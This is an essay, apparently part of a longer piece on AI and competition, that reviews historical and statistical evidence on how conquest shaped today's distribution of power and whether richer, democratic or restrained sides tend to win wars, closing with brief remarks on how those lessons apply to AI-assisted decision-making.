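Dai's game shows how rivals can avoid the waste of conflict and still leave good values at a disadvantage. A surrenders, which prevents a disaster that both players want to avoid but lets the more ruthless player win. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but that some common arguments for this are overconfident. Even if smart agents do avoid it, we would still know little about who would make the concessions.

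Where deals can't help, Carlsmith considers restricting competition, including through enforced limits on military power, technological progress and growth. He compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. Whoever enforced the limits would need great foresight and control, and could easily become a tyrant or stop all progress. The limits could also protect people who don't deserve it, as guilds and monopolies have done by keeping out competitors.

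Carlsmith doesn't think the recent success of liberal societies settles whether such measures are necessary. These societies have done well for about a hundred years, which is a short record for concluding that no harsher system could beat them.

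## How much of today's distribution of power was decided by war?

A hundred years is a short record, so this section covers a longer period and how today's holders of land, wealth and power came to hold them. Military spending is the easiest thing to measure. It reached $2,887 billion worldwide in 2025, which was 2.5 percent of world output, or $352 per person, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). China spent about 1.7 percent of its output, the United States 3.1 percent, Russia 7.5 percent and Ukraine 40 percent.

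These figures measure what countries spend on conflict, which can be far less than what they stand to lose in it. In 2025 the United States allocated $9.9 billion, about 1 percent of its military spending, to its Columbia-class submarines, which will carry nuclear missiles and are meant to protect the whole country.

Contest theory doesn't let us infer the stakes from spending either. In the simplest contest, two equal rivals compete for a fixed prize with a decisiveness of 1, and each does best to spend a quarter of the prize's value. If all military spending came from contests like this, the prizes would be worth only 5 percent of a year's output. But a country with no hope of winning won't spend much, however large the prize. Two countries with secure nuclear weapons may also spend little, even though each could lose everything.

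### Who lives where

The strongest evidence that conquest has decided much of today's distribution of power comes from the Americas. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying in the Americas after 1492* (Koch et al., 2019) estimates that about 60 million people lived there when Columbus arrived, and that the population fell by about 90 percent over the next century. Epidemics, including smallpox and measles, caused most of the deaths, and war, forced labour and famine added to them.

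So disease did most of the killing, but Spain, Portugal, Britain and later the independent American states settled who owned the land afterwards largely by force. In tropical Africa, by contrast, malaria and yellow fever killed so many Europeans that they conquered little of the interior before the late nineteenth century.

Louis Putterman and David Weil's *Post-1500 Population Flows and the Long-Run Determinants of Economic Growth and Inequality* (2010) estimates, for each of 165 countries, where the ancestors of today's population lived in 1500. About 81 percent of the world's people live in countries where more than 90 percent of this ancestry is local. About 10 percent live in countries where less than 30 percent is local, and most of those countries are in the Americas.

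Millions of Italians and Poles moved to the United States by choice, while slave traders shipped about 12 million Africans across the Atlantic by force. Neither movement was itself a conquest, but conquest determined whose laws both groups arrived under and who had land to give away.

The data also show how unusual the Americas are. For most of humanity, conquest changed who governed and collected taxes but did not replace the population. Britain ruled much of India for nearly two centuries, yet almost everybody in India today descends from people who lived there in 1500.

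It is hard to say how much influence the conquest of the Americas transferred. Maddison estimates that the two continents produced about 3 percent of world output in 1500. Today they produce about a third. The conquest was a small shift in world power if we count what changed hands at the time, but perhaps the largest in history if we count what people later produced on that land. Growth accounts for most of the increase, but conquest had already determined whose descendants and institutions would benefit from it.

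Putterman and Weil found that a country's income today is much more closely correlated with how early its people's ancestors had farming and organised states than with how early those things appeared in the country itself. The United States, for example, is rich even though no large state existed on its territory in 1500. This correlation can't show what the conquered societies would have become if outsiders had left them alone.

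### Which states survived

Conquest has also removed many governments without replacing their people. Tanisha Fazal, a political scientist, counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) reports that this happened about once every three years from 1816 to 1945, which comes to about 43 deaths. The world then had about a third as many states as it has now, and about a quarter of them died violently at some point. Fazal's *State Death* notes that half of the countries on an 1816 map no longer exist.

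Some of these states joined a larger neighbour by agreement rather than falling to an invader. The total also depends on what counts as a state. *Before Colonization*, in the Asian Review of Books, reviews a book by Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths that lists many non-Western states, including short-lived ones such as Dagestan (1834 to 1859). On their count, the number of states was already falling after 1820. Under Lemke's definition in *How States Die*, Somalia died in 1991, although no other country had conquered it.

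*State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004) found that states caught between two rivals were the most vulnerable. Each rival fears that the other will gain an advantage by taking the country between them. This is the commitment problem again, except that a third party suffers the harm. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795, and it did not regain independence for more than a century.

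But Poland came back, as did about half of the states that have died violently since 1816. Fazal finds that nationalist resistance is an important predictor of whether a state returns, and that few occupations have achieved their long-term political aims. A conquest may be reversed even after several generations, though Poles had good reason to think theirs was permanent during 123 years of foreign rule.

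### Did war create large states?

The sociologist Charles Tilly thought that war explained why strong states exist: "war made the state, and states made war". *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) tested part of this by matching maps of European borders with records of conflicts from 1490 to 1790. It confirmed that warfare played a crucial role in the territorial expansion of European states, and found that states which grew through war tended to grow more later. Land brought in taxes and recruits, which helped a ruler take more land, so conquest could make further conquest easier, much as growth speeds up further growth when it is superexponential.

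European rulers in the age of Louis XIV often spent well over half of their revenue on war. Governments now spend about 7 percent of their budgets on the military, so a finding about that period may not apply well to the present.

Peter Turchin and colleagues covered a far longer period in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022). They used Seshat, a database of what historians and archaeologists know about past societies. They measured how large each society was, how many levels of hierarchy it had and how specialised its government was. They looked for conditions in one period that predicted a larger and more complex society in the next. They tested 17 possible causes, including several unrelated to war, in more than 100,000 combinations.

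The best combination contained productive agriculture and new military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BCE. The favoured explanation is competition between societies. Once its neighbours had cavalry, a small society had to join a larger one, build a comparable army or risk defeat. Large societies could support larger armies.

The order of events makes it less likely that large states simply invented better weapons, but it can't rule out some other cause that affected both. The study also measures which weapons people had, not how many wars they fought or who won. Its best explanation includes farming as well as fighting. A society needed enough food to support a large population and its cavalry's horses.

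### Two centuries of unequal growth

Since about 1820, unequal growth has moved more of the world's output between countries than conquest has. Maddison's estimates give these shares of world output:

| | 1820 | 1913 | 1950 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 33% | 9% | 5% | 12% |
| India | 16% | 8% | 4% | 5% |
| Western Europe | 24% | 34% | 26% | 21% |
| United States | 2% | 19% | 27% | 22% |

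China's share of world output fell by 28 percentage points between 1820 and 1950, one of the largest losses of share on record. China produced slightly more at the end of that period than at the start, but world output grew nearly eightfold, which is enough to explain the whole fall.

China fought several wars while its economy stagnated, though. Britain fought two wars to open China's markets, the Taiping Rebellion killed at least 20 million people, and Japan invaded in the 1930s. These wars must explain some of the stagnation, but it's hard to say how much.

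Historians have long argued about how much colonies contributed to Western growth. Patrick O'Brien (1982), in *European Economic Development*, estimated that profits from trade with Asia, Africa and the Americas could have paid for about 15 percent of British investment during the Industrial Revolution. He concluded that this trade was peripheral to Europe's growth.

Kenneth Pomeranz thought that land mattered more than profits. *The Great Divergence* (2000) calculates that replacing the cotton Britain imported from the Americas in 1830 with wool would have required about 23 million acres for sheep, more than all of Britain's crop and pasture land combined. On this view, the Americas allowed Britain to industrialise without running out of land.

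Britain could buy cotton without owning the fields, however. By 1830 most of it came from the United States, which had been independent for almost fifty years. But enslaved people grew that cotton, much of it on land the United States had recently taken from Native American nations. Conquest was therefore part of the reason it was so abundant and cheap.

The effect on the colonies is just as hard to isolate. In Maddison's figures, India's income per person rose by only about a sixth between 1820 and 1950, mostly under British rule. But China's fell by about a quarter over the same period, though no foreign power ever governed the whole country, so India's slow growth isn't strong evidence against colonial rule. Japan kept its independence until 1945, and its income per person nearly tripled. Independence may have been necessary for Japan's success, but China's experience shows that it wasn't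 enough.

Colonial conquest probably explains a modest part of how Europe grew rich and a larger part of why the United States could become so big. The American share of world output rose from 2 percent to 27 percent in 130 years through work, invention, investment and immigration. But the country could not have grown nearly that large within its 1783 borders.

### How long does destruction last?

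If war matters mainly because it destroys things, its effects should fade as people rebuild. Donald Davis and David Weinstein tested this in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), using the populations of 114 Japanese cities. In the Second World War, American bombers attacked 66 cities, destroyed nearly half of their buildings (about 2.2 million) and killed some 300,000 people. The damage ranged from almost none in Kyoto to two-thirds of the built-up area in Hiroshima.

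Davis and Weinstein used deaths and destroyed buildings to estimate how much of each city's decline from 1940 to 1947 came from the bombing. They then looked at how fast the same cities grew up to 1960. The hardest-hit cities grew faster than the others, and this extra growth cancelled out almost the entire loss, so the damage was mostly temporary. Most cities regained their place in the size ranking within about 15 years. Nagasaki was back on its prewar trend by 1960, and Hiroshima by about 1975. In later work, they found that bombed cities also tended to recover the industries they'd had before the war.

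Japan was already an industrial country, so its recovery might have been exceptional. Vietnam was much poorer, and the United States dropped at least three times as many tons of bombs on Indochina as were used in the whole of the Second World War. *The Long-run Impact of Bombing Vietnam* (Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland, 2011) uses American military records to compare 584 districts. A tenth of the districts received about 70 percent of the bombs.

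Simply comparing heavily bombed districts with others could mislead, because American commanders may have chosen districts that were already unusual. Miguel and Roland therefore also used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the line that divided North and South Vietnam after 1954. Districts near the line suffered far more bombing, whatever their economic prospects. Miguel and Roland found no reliable sign that heavy bombing had left districts with more poverty, lower consumption, worse infrastructure, less literacy or fewer people by 2002.

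Neither study shows that the bombing did no lasting harm. It killed people, and a comparison between districts can't detect a loss that the whole country shared. If the war made every part of Vietnam 20 percent poorer, heavily and lightly bombed districts would still look alike. Government spending probably also helped damaged areas recover, since Vietnam directed investment to them. That makes the result less relevant to a defeated country whose conqueror doesn't want to rebuild it.

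In *The Costs of Major Wars* (1977), A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler estimated what whole countries would have produced without the two world wars by extending their prewar growth into the postwar years. Defeated countries fell furthest behind at first, but then grew faster than the winners and caught up with their old growth path within about 15 to 20 years. Organski and Kugler called this the phoenix factor. In the most striking case, Japan's share of world output rose from 3 percent in 1950 to nearly 8 percent in 1973, according to Maddison's figures.

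This evidence covers a few industrial countries in two wars, which makes it weak support for a general law. Extending a prewar trend is also only a guess about what peace would have brought. After 1945 the United States wanted Germany and Japan to recover, and gave them aid and access to its markets. (Aid can't be the whole explanation, since Britain received more than twice as much Marshall Plan money as West Germany and grew more slowly.)

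Recovery is less complete after civil wars. In *Growth Dynamics* (2008), Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena studied 190 countries and found that a civil war typically reduced output by about 6 percent, and that about half of that loss remained ten years later. Rebuilding a government and citizens' trust in each other may take much longer than rebuilding factories.

### What a defeat can change for good

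Germany and Japan regained their growth, but not everything they lost in the war. Germany lost about a quarter of its 1937 territory, and its neighbours expelled around 12 million Germans. Königsberg is now Kaliningrad, a Russian city with a Russian population. Japan lost its empire and adopted a constitution, drafted under American occupation, that renounces war. In 2025 it spent 1.4 percent of its output on its military, the highest share since 1958.

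Korea shows how much can depend on where a war stops. Japan had ruled it as a single colony until 1945, when the United States and the Soviet Union divided it at the 38th parallel. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950 and by August had taken everything except the south-eastern corner. By November, American-led forces had driven the North's army almost to the Chinese border. Then China entered the war, and the armistice of 1953 left the dividing line close to the 38th parallel.

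By the 1953 armistice in Korea, American bombing had flattened most of the North's towns, and armies had fought over Seoul four times. Both sides should have recovered from that destruction by about 1970. The armistice had a longer effect because it left in place two governments that ran their economies very differently. The Bank of Korea now estimates the North's income per person at about one-thirtieth of the South's. If incomes were equal in 1953, the South's must have grown about 5 percent a year faster for 70 years.

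North Korea had inherited most of the peninsula's heavy industry, and by many estimates its incomes stayed level with the South's or ahead of them until the 1970s. The war affected incomes indirectly, by settling who would govern each half, and those governments' later choices produced the gap. An outright victory for either side in 1950 would have put the whole peninsula, now home to nearly 80 million people, under that side's government.

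South Korea's rise therefore came partly from war and not only from growth, because a war that determines a country's institutions can set its growth rate for decades.

Germany offers a cleaner comparison between the effects of bombing and of new borders. In *The Costs of Remoteness* (2008), Stephen Redding and Daniel Sturm studied 119 West German cities, 20 of which were close to the new border with East Germany and cut off from nearby markets. Relative to the other cities, the populations of those 20 grew about 0.75 percentage points a year more slowly between 1950 and 1988 than they had before. By 1988 they were about a quarter smaller than they would otherwise have been. Japan's bombed cities had recovered in less than half that time.

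People generally rebuild what war destroys, while changes in who rules a place or who lives there tend to persist. A bombed city usually keeps its harbour, its roads and its people's skills, so anyone who rebuilds there can expect to profit. But the new owners of a conquered province would lose by returning it, and they control the army and the courts.

Conquests have lasted longer where the conquerors replaced the population than where they only ruled it. Just before the First World War, Britain ruled close to a quarter of the world's population, but it gave up almost all of its empire within a few decades of 1945. France had settled about a million Europeans in Algeria, where they were only a tenth of the population, and nearly all of them left when Algeria became independent in 1962. In the United States, Argentina and Australia, settlers became the great majority, and their descendants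 still govern.

Foreign rule may affect a place long after it ends. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), Melissa Dell studied a system of forced labour that Spain ran in Peru and Bolivia from 1573 to 1812. She compared Peruvian districts on either side of the system's old boundary and found that households inside it now consume about 25 percent less than those outside. Morgan Kelly later warned, in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), that many such studies overstate their certainty, because neighbouring places resemble each other for all sorts of reasons. Such lasting effects are plausible, but their size is much less certain than the survival of a border or a population.

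### Conquest since 1945

Countries now rarely try to conquer other countries outright. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but an American-led alliance drove it out within seven months. No country then tried to conquer the whole of another internationally recognised state until Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

Smaller seizures have continued. The political scientist Dan Altman has collected data on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, according to a notice of his book *Taking Territory* (Dickey Center, *Dan Altman*, 2026). Before 1945, countries attempting conquest often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Today they more often seize a small area and try to avoid a war. They tend to pick places with few inhabitants and no garrison, and gamble that the owner won't think them worth fighting over (Altman, *The Evolution of Territorial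 Conquest After 1945*, 2020).

This strategy is called a fait accompli. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 was an unusually large one. According to the US Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, Ukraine lost 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and most of its navy, with only one Ukrainian casualty.

Countries seize land much more often than they gain it by threats. Altman (2017), in *By fait accompli, not coercion*, counted 112 land grabs between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 cases in which a public threat persuaded a country to hand over territory. This is some evidence against the idea that the weaker side usually sees it would lose and gives way in advance, though it's limited because the count leaves out quiet concessions made to avoid a threat. Still, states seem to bargain over territory less smoothly than the simple theory suggests.

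Many of the seized areas are worth very little. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that neither an area's resources nor the ethnicity of its inhabitants can explain most attempts to seize territory. Those responsible often want to be seen taking territory, and officers may hope that it will help their careers. If so, much of modern conquest isn't an attempt to gain lasting influence for the conquering country.

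Researchers disagree about why large conquests became rare. Fazal mainly credits a norm against taking territory by force, which the United States helped write into the UN Charter, but also mentions nuclear weapons and the growth of trade. Altman finds little support for this explanation in the newer data. If states objected to conquest as such, small seizures should have declined too, but seizures of thinly populated, undefended places haven't. Altman concludes that large conquests declined because states have become more reluctant to risk war.

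The timing is also disputed. Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro trace the change to the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war. *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest* objects that, in the data they use, accepted conquests had almost stopped by 1921. O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, adds that other governments often refuse to recognise the results of the wars that still happen, so the conqueror holds the land without secure legal title.

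The norm against taking territory by force can weaken if powerful countries stop defending it, and Hathaway and Shapiro (2025) warn in *Might Unmakes Right* that Donald Trump's threats to seize territory are undermining it. Fear of nuclear war doesn't depend on respect for the UN Charter, so it might restrain governments for longer, though mostly in disputes that involve a nuclear power or its allies.

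Schultz (2025), in *Holding the World Together?*, is more hopeful about most borders, finding that about 80 percent of neighbouring pairs of countries have either never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least twenty years ago. Only 7 percent, or 24 pairs, have an active dispute in which either side has used or threatened force in the past two decades. New disputes are very rare after twenty years without one. Many of these undisputed borders resulted from old wars, so their stability preserves earlier conquests.

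Recent wars have moved very little of the world's output. SIPRI's figures imply that Ukraine produced about $210 billion in 2025, less than 0.2 percent of the world total. Russia spent about $190 billion on its military that year and held roughly a fifth of Ukraine's land. Even conquering all of Ukraine would hardly have changed Russia's share of the world economy. But for Ukrainians, the war decides whether they have a state of their own. It has also changed how much other countries spend on their militaries. European military spending rose by 14 percent in 2025 alone.

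Azerbaijan's recapture of Nagorno-Karabakh, a disputed region smaller than Connecticut, had a negligible effect on world power. But more than 100,000 Armenians, nearly the region's whole population, fled within days of the final attack in September 2023. Judging by history, this change in population will outlast any damage to buildings.

Data on conquest between states leave out civil wars, but China's civil war probably did more to decide today's distribution of power than all the conquests between states since 1945 combined. The Communists won in 1949 and took control of a country with more than a fifth of the world's people but only about 5 percent of its output. China now produces about 17 percent of world output, and the same party still governs it. Most of that increase came from growth after the party changed its economic policies in 1978, but the war had decided which party would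 make those policies.

The largest loss of territory since the end of the European empires involved very little fighting. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the government in Moscow lost about a quarter of its land and half of its population, although it had thousands of nuclear weapons and no foreign army had attacked it.

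## Do richer or more restrained sides win wars?

A country that outgrows its neighbours can afford more soldiers and weapons. If richer countries also win most wars, conflict mostly preserves the shares of influence that growth has already produced, and the optimistic claim is more likely to be true than it seems. A restrained party would then have little to fear from war as long as it kept investing. It would be in much more danger if the side that struck first or was most willing to kill civilians usually won.

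### Output in the two world wars

*The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) compares the two sides' output. In 1938, Britain and France together had only about 70 percent of the output of Germany, Italy and Japan. With their colonies included, they led by 1.4 to 1. With the Soviet Union and the United States also included, the main Allied powers' prewar output was 2.4 times that of the Axis powers. The ratio fell to 2 to 1 in 1941, after Germany had defeated France, and rose to 3.3 to 1 by 1944, when American output was nearly twice its 1938 level. Between 1942 and 1944, the Allies made about five times as many tanks and two and a half times as many combat aircraft as the Axis.

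For more than two years this hardly seemed to matter. Germany and Japan conquered huge territories through surprise, speed and troops who fought better. Harrison thinks economics decided the outcome only after the two countries had failed to win quickly and the war had become one of attrition.

Harrison (2004), in *Why the Rich Won*, finds the same pattern in the First World War. The Allies and their empires started the war with about three times the output of Germany and its partners, but Germany still came close to defeating France in the first weeks. In both wars, the attackers gambled on winning before the other side could use its greater wealth. The gamble failed at the Marne in 1914 and outside Moscow in 1941. After that, Harrison argues, the Allies were rich enough to recover from failures such as Gallipoli, while the Axis lacked the resources to recover from Stalingrad.

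The gamble sometimes worked, though, because a rich country needs to survive the first attack before its wealth can help. In 1940, Germany had slightly fewer soldiers than France, Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands, and made about a fifth less iron and steel, but it defeated their armies on the continent in six weeks.

Alliances also changed the balance far more quickly than growth could have. By the end of 1941, Britain's side had gone from 70 percent of the enemy's output to twice the enemy's output, because Germany had invaded the Soviet Union and Japan had attacked the United States. Growing one percentage point faster than the enemy would have taken more than a century to produce the same change. So even when the richer coalition wins, the country that invested most doesn't necessarily benefit.

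### Which kind of wealth counts?

Total output can be a poor guide to military strength. China produced about 1.4 times as much as Japan and its colonies in 1938, but the Chinese economy collapsed after Japan attacked. Harrison explains that most people in a poor country work on farms that produce little more than the farmers need. If the government drafts them, there isn't enough food, and if factories switch to making weapons, farmers have nothing to buy and stop selling food to the cities.

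The political scientist Michael Beckley turned this into a general measure in *The Power of Nations* (2018). He argues that total output, population and army size all exaggerate the power of large, poor countries, because they leave out what a country must spend on feeding, policing and protecting its own people. He suggests multiplying a country's output by its output per person as a rough measure of what is left over. When he tested this measure on two centuries of wars and disputes involving great powers, it predicted the winners more accurately than output alone or a standard index that combines population, industry and military forces.

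China had 1.4 times Japan's output but less than half its income per person, so multiplying output by income per person puts Japan ahead by at least 1.4 to 1. This measure fits the early years of the war better than total output does, though Japan never conquered all of China.

The same calculation fails for Germany and the Soviet Union. Their prewar output was about equal, and Soviet income per person was 40 percent of Germany's, which would make Germany two and a half times as strong. But the Soviet Union won in the east. It moved 44 percent of its output from civilian to military uses in two years, more than any other major power did in so short a time. Allied aid and the country's size helped, as did coercion, including a system that prevented farmers from withholding food from the towns. A government with more scruples might not have managed this, and Harrison treats the Soviet case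 as an exception to the rule that richer countries mobilise better.

Some writers doubt that anyone can predict wars by adding up resources. The Bulwark's *Why War Still Surprises* reviews a book by the historian Phillips O'Brien, who complains that experts in 2022 widely regarded Russia as a great power despite its weak economy and corrupt politics. According to The Weekly Sift's *Phillips O’Brien’s “War and Power”* (2026), he thinks that analysts focus too much on the forces each side starts with and that the quick victories in their war games seldom happen.

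The war in Ukraine supports O'Brien's doubts about quick victories, but it also fits poorly with predictions based on economic size. SIPRI's figures imply that Russia's economy was about 12 times the size of Ukraine's in 2025, yet after almost four years of full-scale war Russia held only about a fifth of the country. Ukraine had far richer backers, who sent it weapons and money but did not fight themselves.

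### How often do much weaker sides win?

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, studied wars since 1800 in which one side was much stronger. He measured strength by multiplying a country's population by the size of its armed forces. He halved the stronger side's total, since great powers usually have commitments elsewhere, and kept only the wars in which the halved total was still at least five times the weaker side's.

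In a later book with the same title, Arreguin-Toft counts 200 such wars up to 2003. The weaker side won 28.5 percent of them, and it did better over time:

| Period | Wars | Stronger side won |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 80% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 49% |

These gaps in strength are smaller than they sound. Because the measure multiplies two quantities, a country qualifies as the stronger side if it has 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its opponent. Arreguín-Toft also counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. But some of the gaps were much larger. The United States, for example, lost to North Vietnam despite having about ten times its population and ten times as many soldiers.

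The win rates also give a rough estimate of decisiveness, the exponent m in the contest function. If the stronger side has a 3.2 to 1 advantage and wins 71.5 percent of the time, m is about 0.8. If the typical advantage was larger, m would be lower. For 1950 to 1999, m would be about zero. At such values, a party that fights 10 percent less effectively than its rival is at very little disadvantage.

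This is not a reliable guide to a war for survival. The contest function depends on the effort each side makes, and the United States used far less than its full strength in Vietnam. Very weak countries also tend to give in without fighting, so the wars that happen are disproportionately ones the weaker side had a chance of winning.

The political scientist Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that when the weaker side wins, it is because it cares more. North Vietnam's government was fighting for its survival and the American government wasn't, so the American public eventually grew tired of the war. This resembles Hirshleifer's explanation of why poor combatants fight harder. Arreguín-Toft objects that strong countries often persuade themselves that a small war is vital. Britain, for example, fought two tiny republics in southern Africa because it thought the fate of its empire depended on the sea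 route to India. Mack's theory also doesn't explain why strong countries have won less often over time.

Other explanations fit the trend better. The Second World War left many modern weapons in Asia and Africa, along with people who knew how to use them. Nationalism made people more willing to die resisting foreign rule. It may also be that more of the strong countries were democracies, and that democracies were too squeamish to win.

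Arreguín-Toft attributes the outcome to how the two sides' strategies interact. An army can attack the enemy's forces directly or try to break the enemy's will. Guerrillas avoid battles and try to outlast the attacker, so a conventional army wastes its strength chasing them. The stronger side won 76 percent of the time when both sides used the same approach, but the weaker side won 63 percent of the time when they used opposite approaches. Wars with opposite approaches also lasted longer, averaging nearly five years instead of less than three.

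This explains some of the weak side's victories but little of their increase over time. The share of these wars in which the two sides used opposite approaches rose from 6 percent in the early nineteenth century to 22 percent after 1950. At the win rates just given, that rise would have cut the stronger side's overall win rate from about 74 percent to 67 percent. It actually fell from 88 percent to 49 percent.

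A weak side that wins such a war usually drives out an invader. North Vietnam gained South Vietnam, but it took nothing from the United States itself, which remained the world's largest economy. These victories show that a small party can often keep what it has, at least against an enemy with other priorities. They are much weaker evidence that a small party can take influence from a large one.

### Do democracies win more often?

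Nobody has a direct measure of restraint that covers two centuries of wars. The nearest substitute is democracy, since elected leaders have to answer to voters and put up with critics. Many people thought these constraints made democracies weaker in war. President Kennedy said that a democracy was at a disadvantage against a system "built primarily for war".

Reiter and Stam (1998), in *Democracy, War Initiation, and Victory*, found the opposite in data on wars between states since 1816. Their fuller study, *Democracies at War*, covers 197 cases in which a country won or lost a war:

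| Type of government | Won when it started the war | Won when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 14 of 15 (93%) | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| Dictatorship | 21 of 35 (60%) | 16 of 47 (34%) |
| In between | 21 of 36 (58%) | 18 of 45 (40%) |

Reiter and Stam give two reasons why democracies tend to win wars. First, elected leaders who lose a war are likely to lose office, so they start only wars they expect to win. A free press and frank generals also give them better information about their chances. Second, soldiers from democratic societies show more initiative and are better led. Reiter and Stam don't think larger economies explain the pattern.

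Choosing wars carefully can raise a country's win rate without making it stronger. Suppose two equally strong countries each have five opportunities to start a war, with chances of victory of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent. A reckless leader who starts all five can expect to win half of them, while a careful leader who starts only the last two can expect to win 80 percent. The careful country avoids some defeats but also gives up the occasional lucky victory, and it is no more likely than the reckless one to win any particular war.

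In the table, across all types of government, countries that started a war won 65 percent of the time, and the rest won 41 percent. Attackers choose when and whom to fight, so this doesn't prove that striking first helps. But a party that never starts a war will mostly have to fight at times its enemies choose.

### What survives the criticism?

Desch (2002), in *Democracy and Victory*, argues that the type of government hardly matters to who wins wars. He counted the wars again using newer data and at first got similar results. Democracies had won 23 of 28, and the more democratic side had won 36 of 51. He then argued that many of these wars weren't fair tests, because some democracies were far stronger than their opponents, some cared much more about the outcome, some weren't really democracies, and some won alongside a dictatorship that did most of the fighting.

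One case he questions is the Second World War, which appears in one of the data sets as a single democratic victory. He divides it into at least three wars. The democracies lost the first, in France in 1940, to an opponent of about equal strength. In the later European war, the Soviet Union did much of the fighting. Democracy and victory might also have a common cause, because some of the conditions that make a country democratic may also help it win.

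Desch (2003) answers three replies in *Democracy and Victory*. Reiter and Stam objected that he had distorted the result by excluding so many wars. David Lake, whose 1992 study had started the debate, thought Desch's test was unfair. Ajin Choi defended the idea that democracies make better allies, partly because other governments can see how they reach decisions.

Alexander Downes made a more damaging criticism in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* (2009). Reiter and Stam had left out draws and had grouped countries that joined a war later with those that were attacked. When Downes corrected for both, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win. One of the missing draws was Vietnam. American officials knew that escalation would probably bring a long and costly stalemate. President Johnson didn't expect to win, but accountability to voters pushed him into the war because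 he feared that withdrawing would cause a backlash and ruin his domestic programme.

Reiter, Stam and Downes (2009) continued the argument in *Another Skirmish in the Battle over Democracies and War*. In *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory*, Reiter (2010) defended the theory's account of five wars, though he accepts that Vietnam may be an exception. He also cites studies which found that democracies fight shorter wars and become more likely to start a conflict as their odds of winning improve.

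The claim that democracies are better at winning is therefore in some doubt. It rests partly on 15 cases of democracies starting wars, and counting Vietnam alone as a failure would lower their success rate from 93 percent to 88. The older belief that democracies are worse at winning has even less support. Desch rejects it too, and Downes's corrections remove the democratic advantage but don't show a disadvantage.

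Reiter and Stam count a country as the winner if it achieved its military goals by the end of the fighting. By that standard, Germany won its war against France in 1940, although within five years it had lost everything it gained. Reiter prefers this standard because people can agree on it, whereas they still argue about whether Israel benefited from winning the Six-Day War. The standard is sensible for a study of armies, but it makes the win rates less useful for judging who gains lasting influence.

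### Does attacking civilians help?

Democracy is also a poor measure of scruples about killing civilians. Britain and the United States firebombed Dresden, and the United States firebombed Tokyo and dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. To find out whether such scruples make a side less likely to win, we need direct evidence about attacks on civilians.

Arreguín-Toft expects the answer to depend on how the enemy fights. Bombing cities to break a country's will tends to backfire when its army is fighting a conventional defence. German bombing made the British more determined, and three years of American bombing didn't persuade North Vietnam to give up its war aims. His statistics are less convincing than these examples. He counts a bombing campaign as an attack on civilians if it continued after damage reports cast doubt on whether it was working, so some campaigns are in the category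 partly because they were failing.

He thinks brutality can work against guerrillas, because they need civilians to feed, hide and replace them. In the South African War of 1899 to 1902, Britain held Boer families in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, more than all the soldiers killed on both sides. The Boer commanders had considered surrendering in 1900 but fought on as guerrillas, partly because they believed the British would behave decently, and they lost the war.

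More detailed studies of single wars disagree. Jason Lyall, in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009), compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery had shelled with similar villages it hadn't. Insurgent attacks fell by 24 percent more in the shelled villages.

In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin found the reverse in Vietnam, where heavier bombing increased communist military and political activity. The American military used a computer to combine answers to 169 questions into a security score for each hamlet, then rounded the score to a grade. Hamlets just below a cut-off were almost identical to those just above it, but they were bombed more because of their worse grade. Comparing the two groups gives better evidence of cause and effect than we have for most wars, though only for Vietnam.

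Killing civilians seems to help weak groups even less. Max Abrahms, in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), studied 28 groups with 42 political aims between them. They achieved 7 percent of those aims, and groups that mainly attacked civilians did worst.

Brutality also has practical disadvantages. Enemies who expect to be murdered have less reason to surrender, other countries may intervene, and soldiers who are used to killing prisoners become worse at fighting armies. In 1940 a German general complained that the massacres in Poland were spreading "tremendous brutalization and moral depravity" among his men. Refusing to kill civilians probably puts a party at little disadvantage in a war between armies. The disadvantage may be greater if the party is trying to rule people who don't want to be ruled, though the Vietnamese evidence makes even that doubtful.

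### What carries over to AI?

History gives a restrained principal some reason for confidence, because public accountability and scruples about means haven't clearly made countries lose, and wealth has helped them win long wars. But these wars were all between human armies, and most lasted months or years. The United States stayed out of the Second World War for more than two years and then needed more time to mobilise. None of the studies tests how a party that decides slowly fares when events unfold within hours.

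A slow principal could let its AI systems decide for it, as Christiano suggests, but it might then lose the advantage that Reiter and Stam attribute to democracies, which comes from open debate before a war. Reiter sees a problem when leaders plan in secret, or when they don't understand military matters and accept their generals' advice uncritically, as he thinks Israel's leaders did before invading Lebanon in 1982. Leaders who can't follow their AI advisers' reasoning would be in a similar position, though faithful advisers might still give them better odds than the generals did.

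Past victories by weaker sides are probably a poorer guide to wars fought with robots. Guerrillas win mostly by outlasting an enemy whose public is tired of casualties. A government that fights with robots can continue for as long as it can pay for them, and it may not need the local population for anything.

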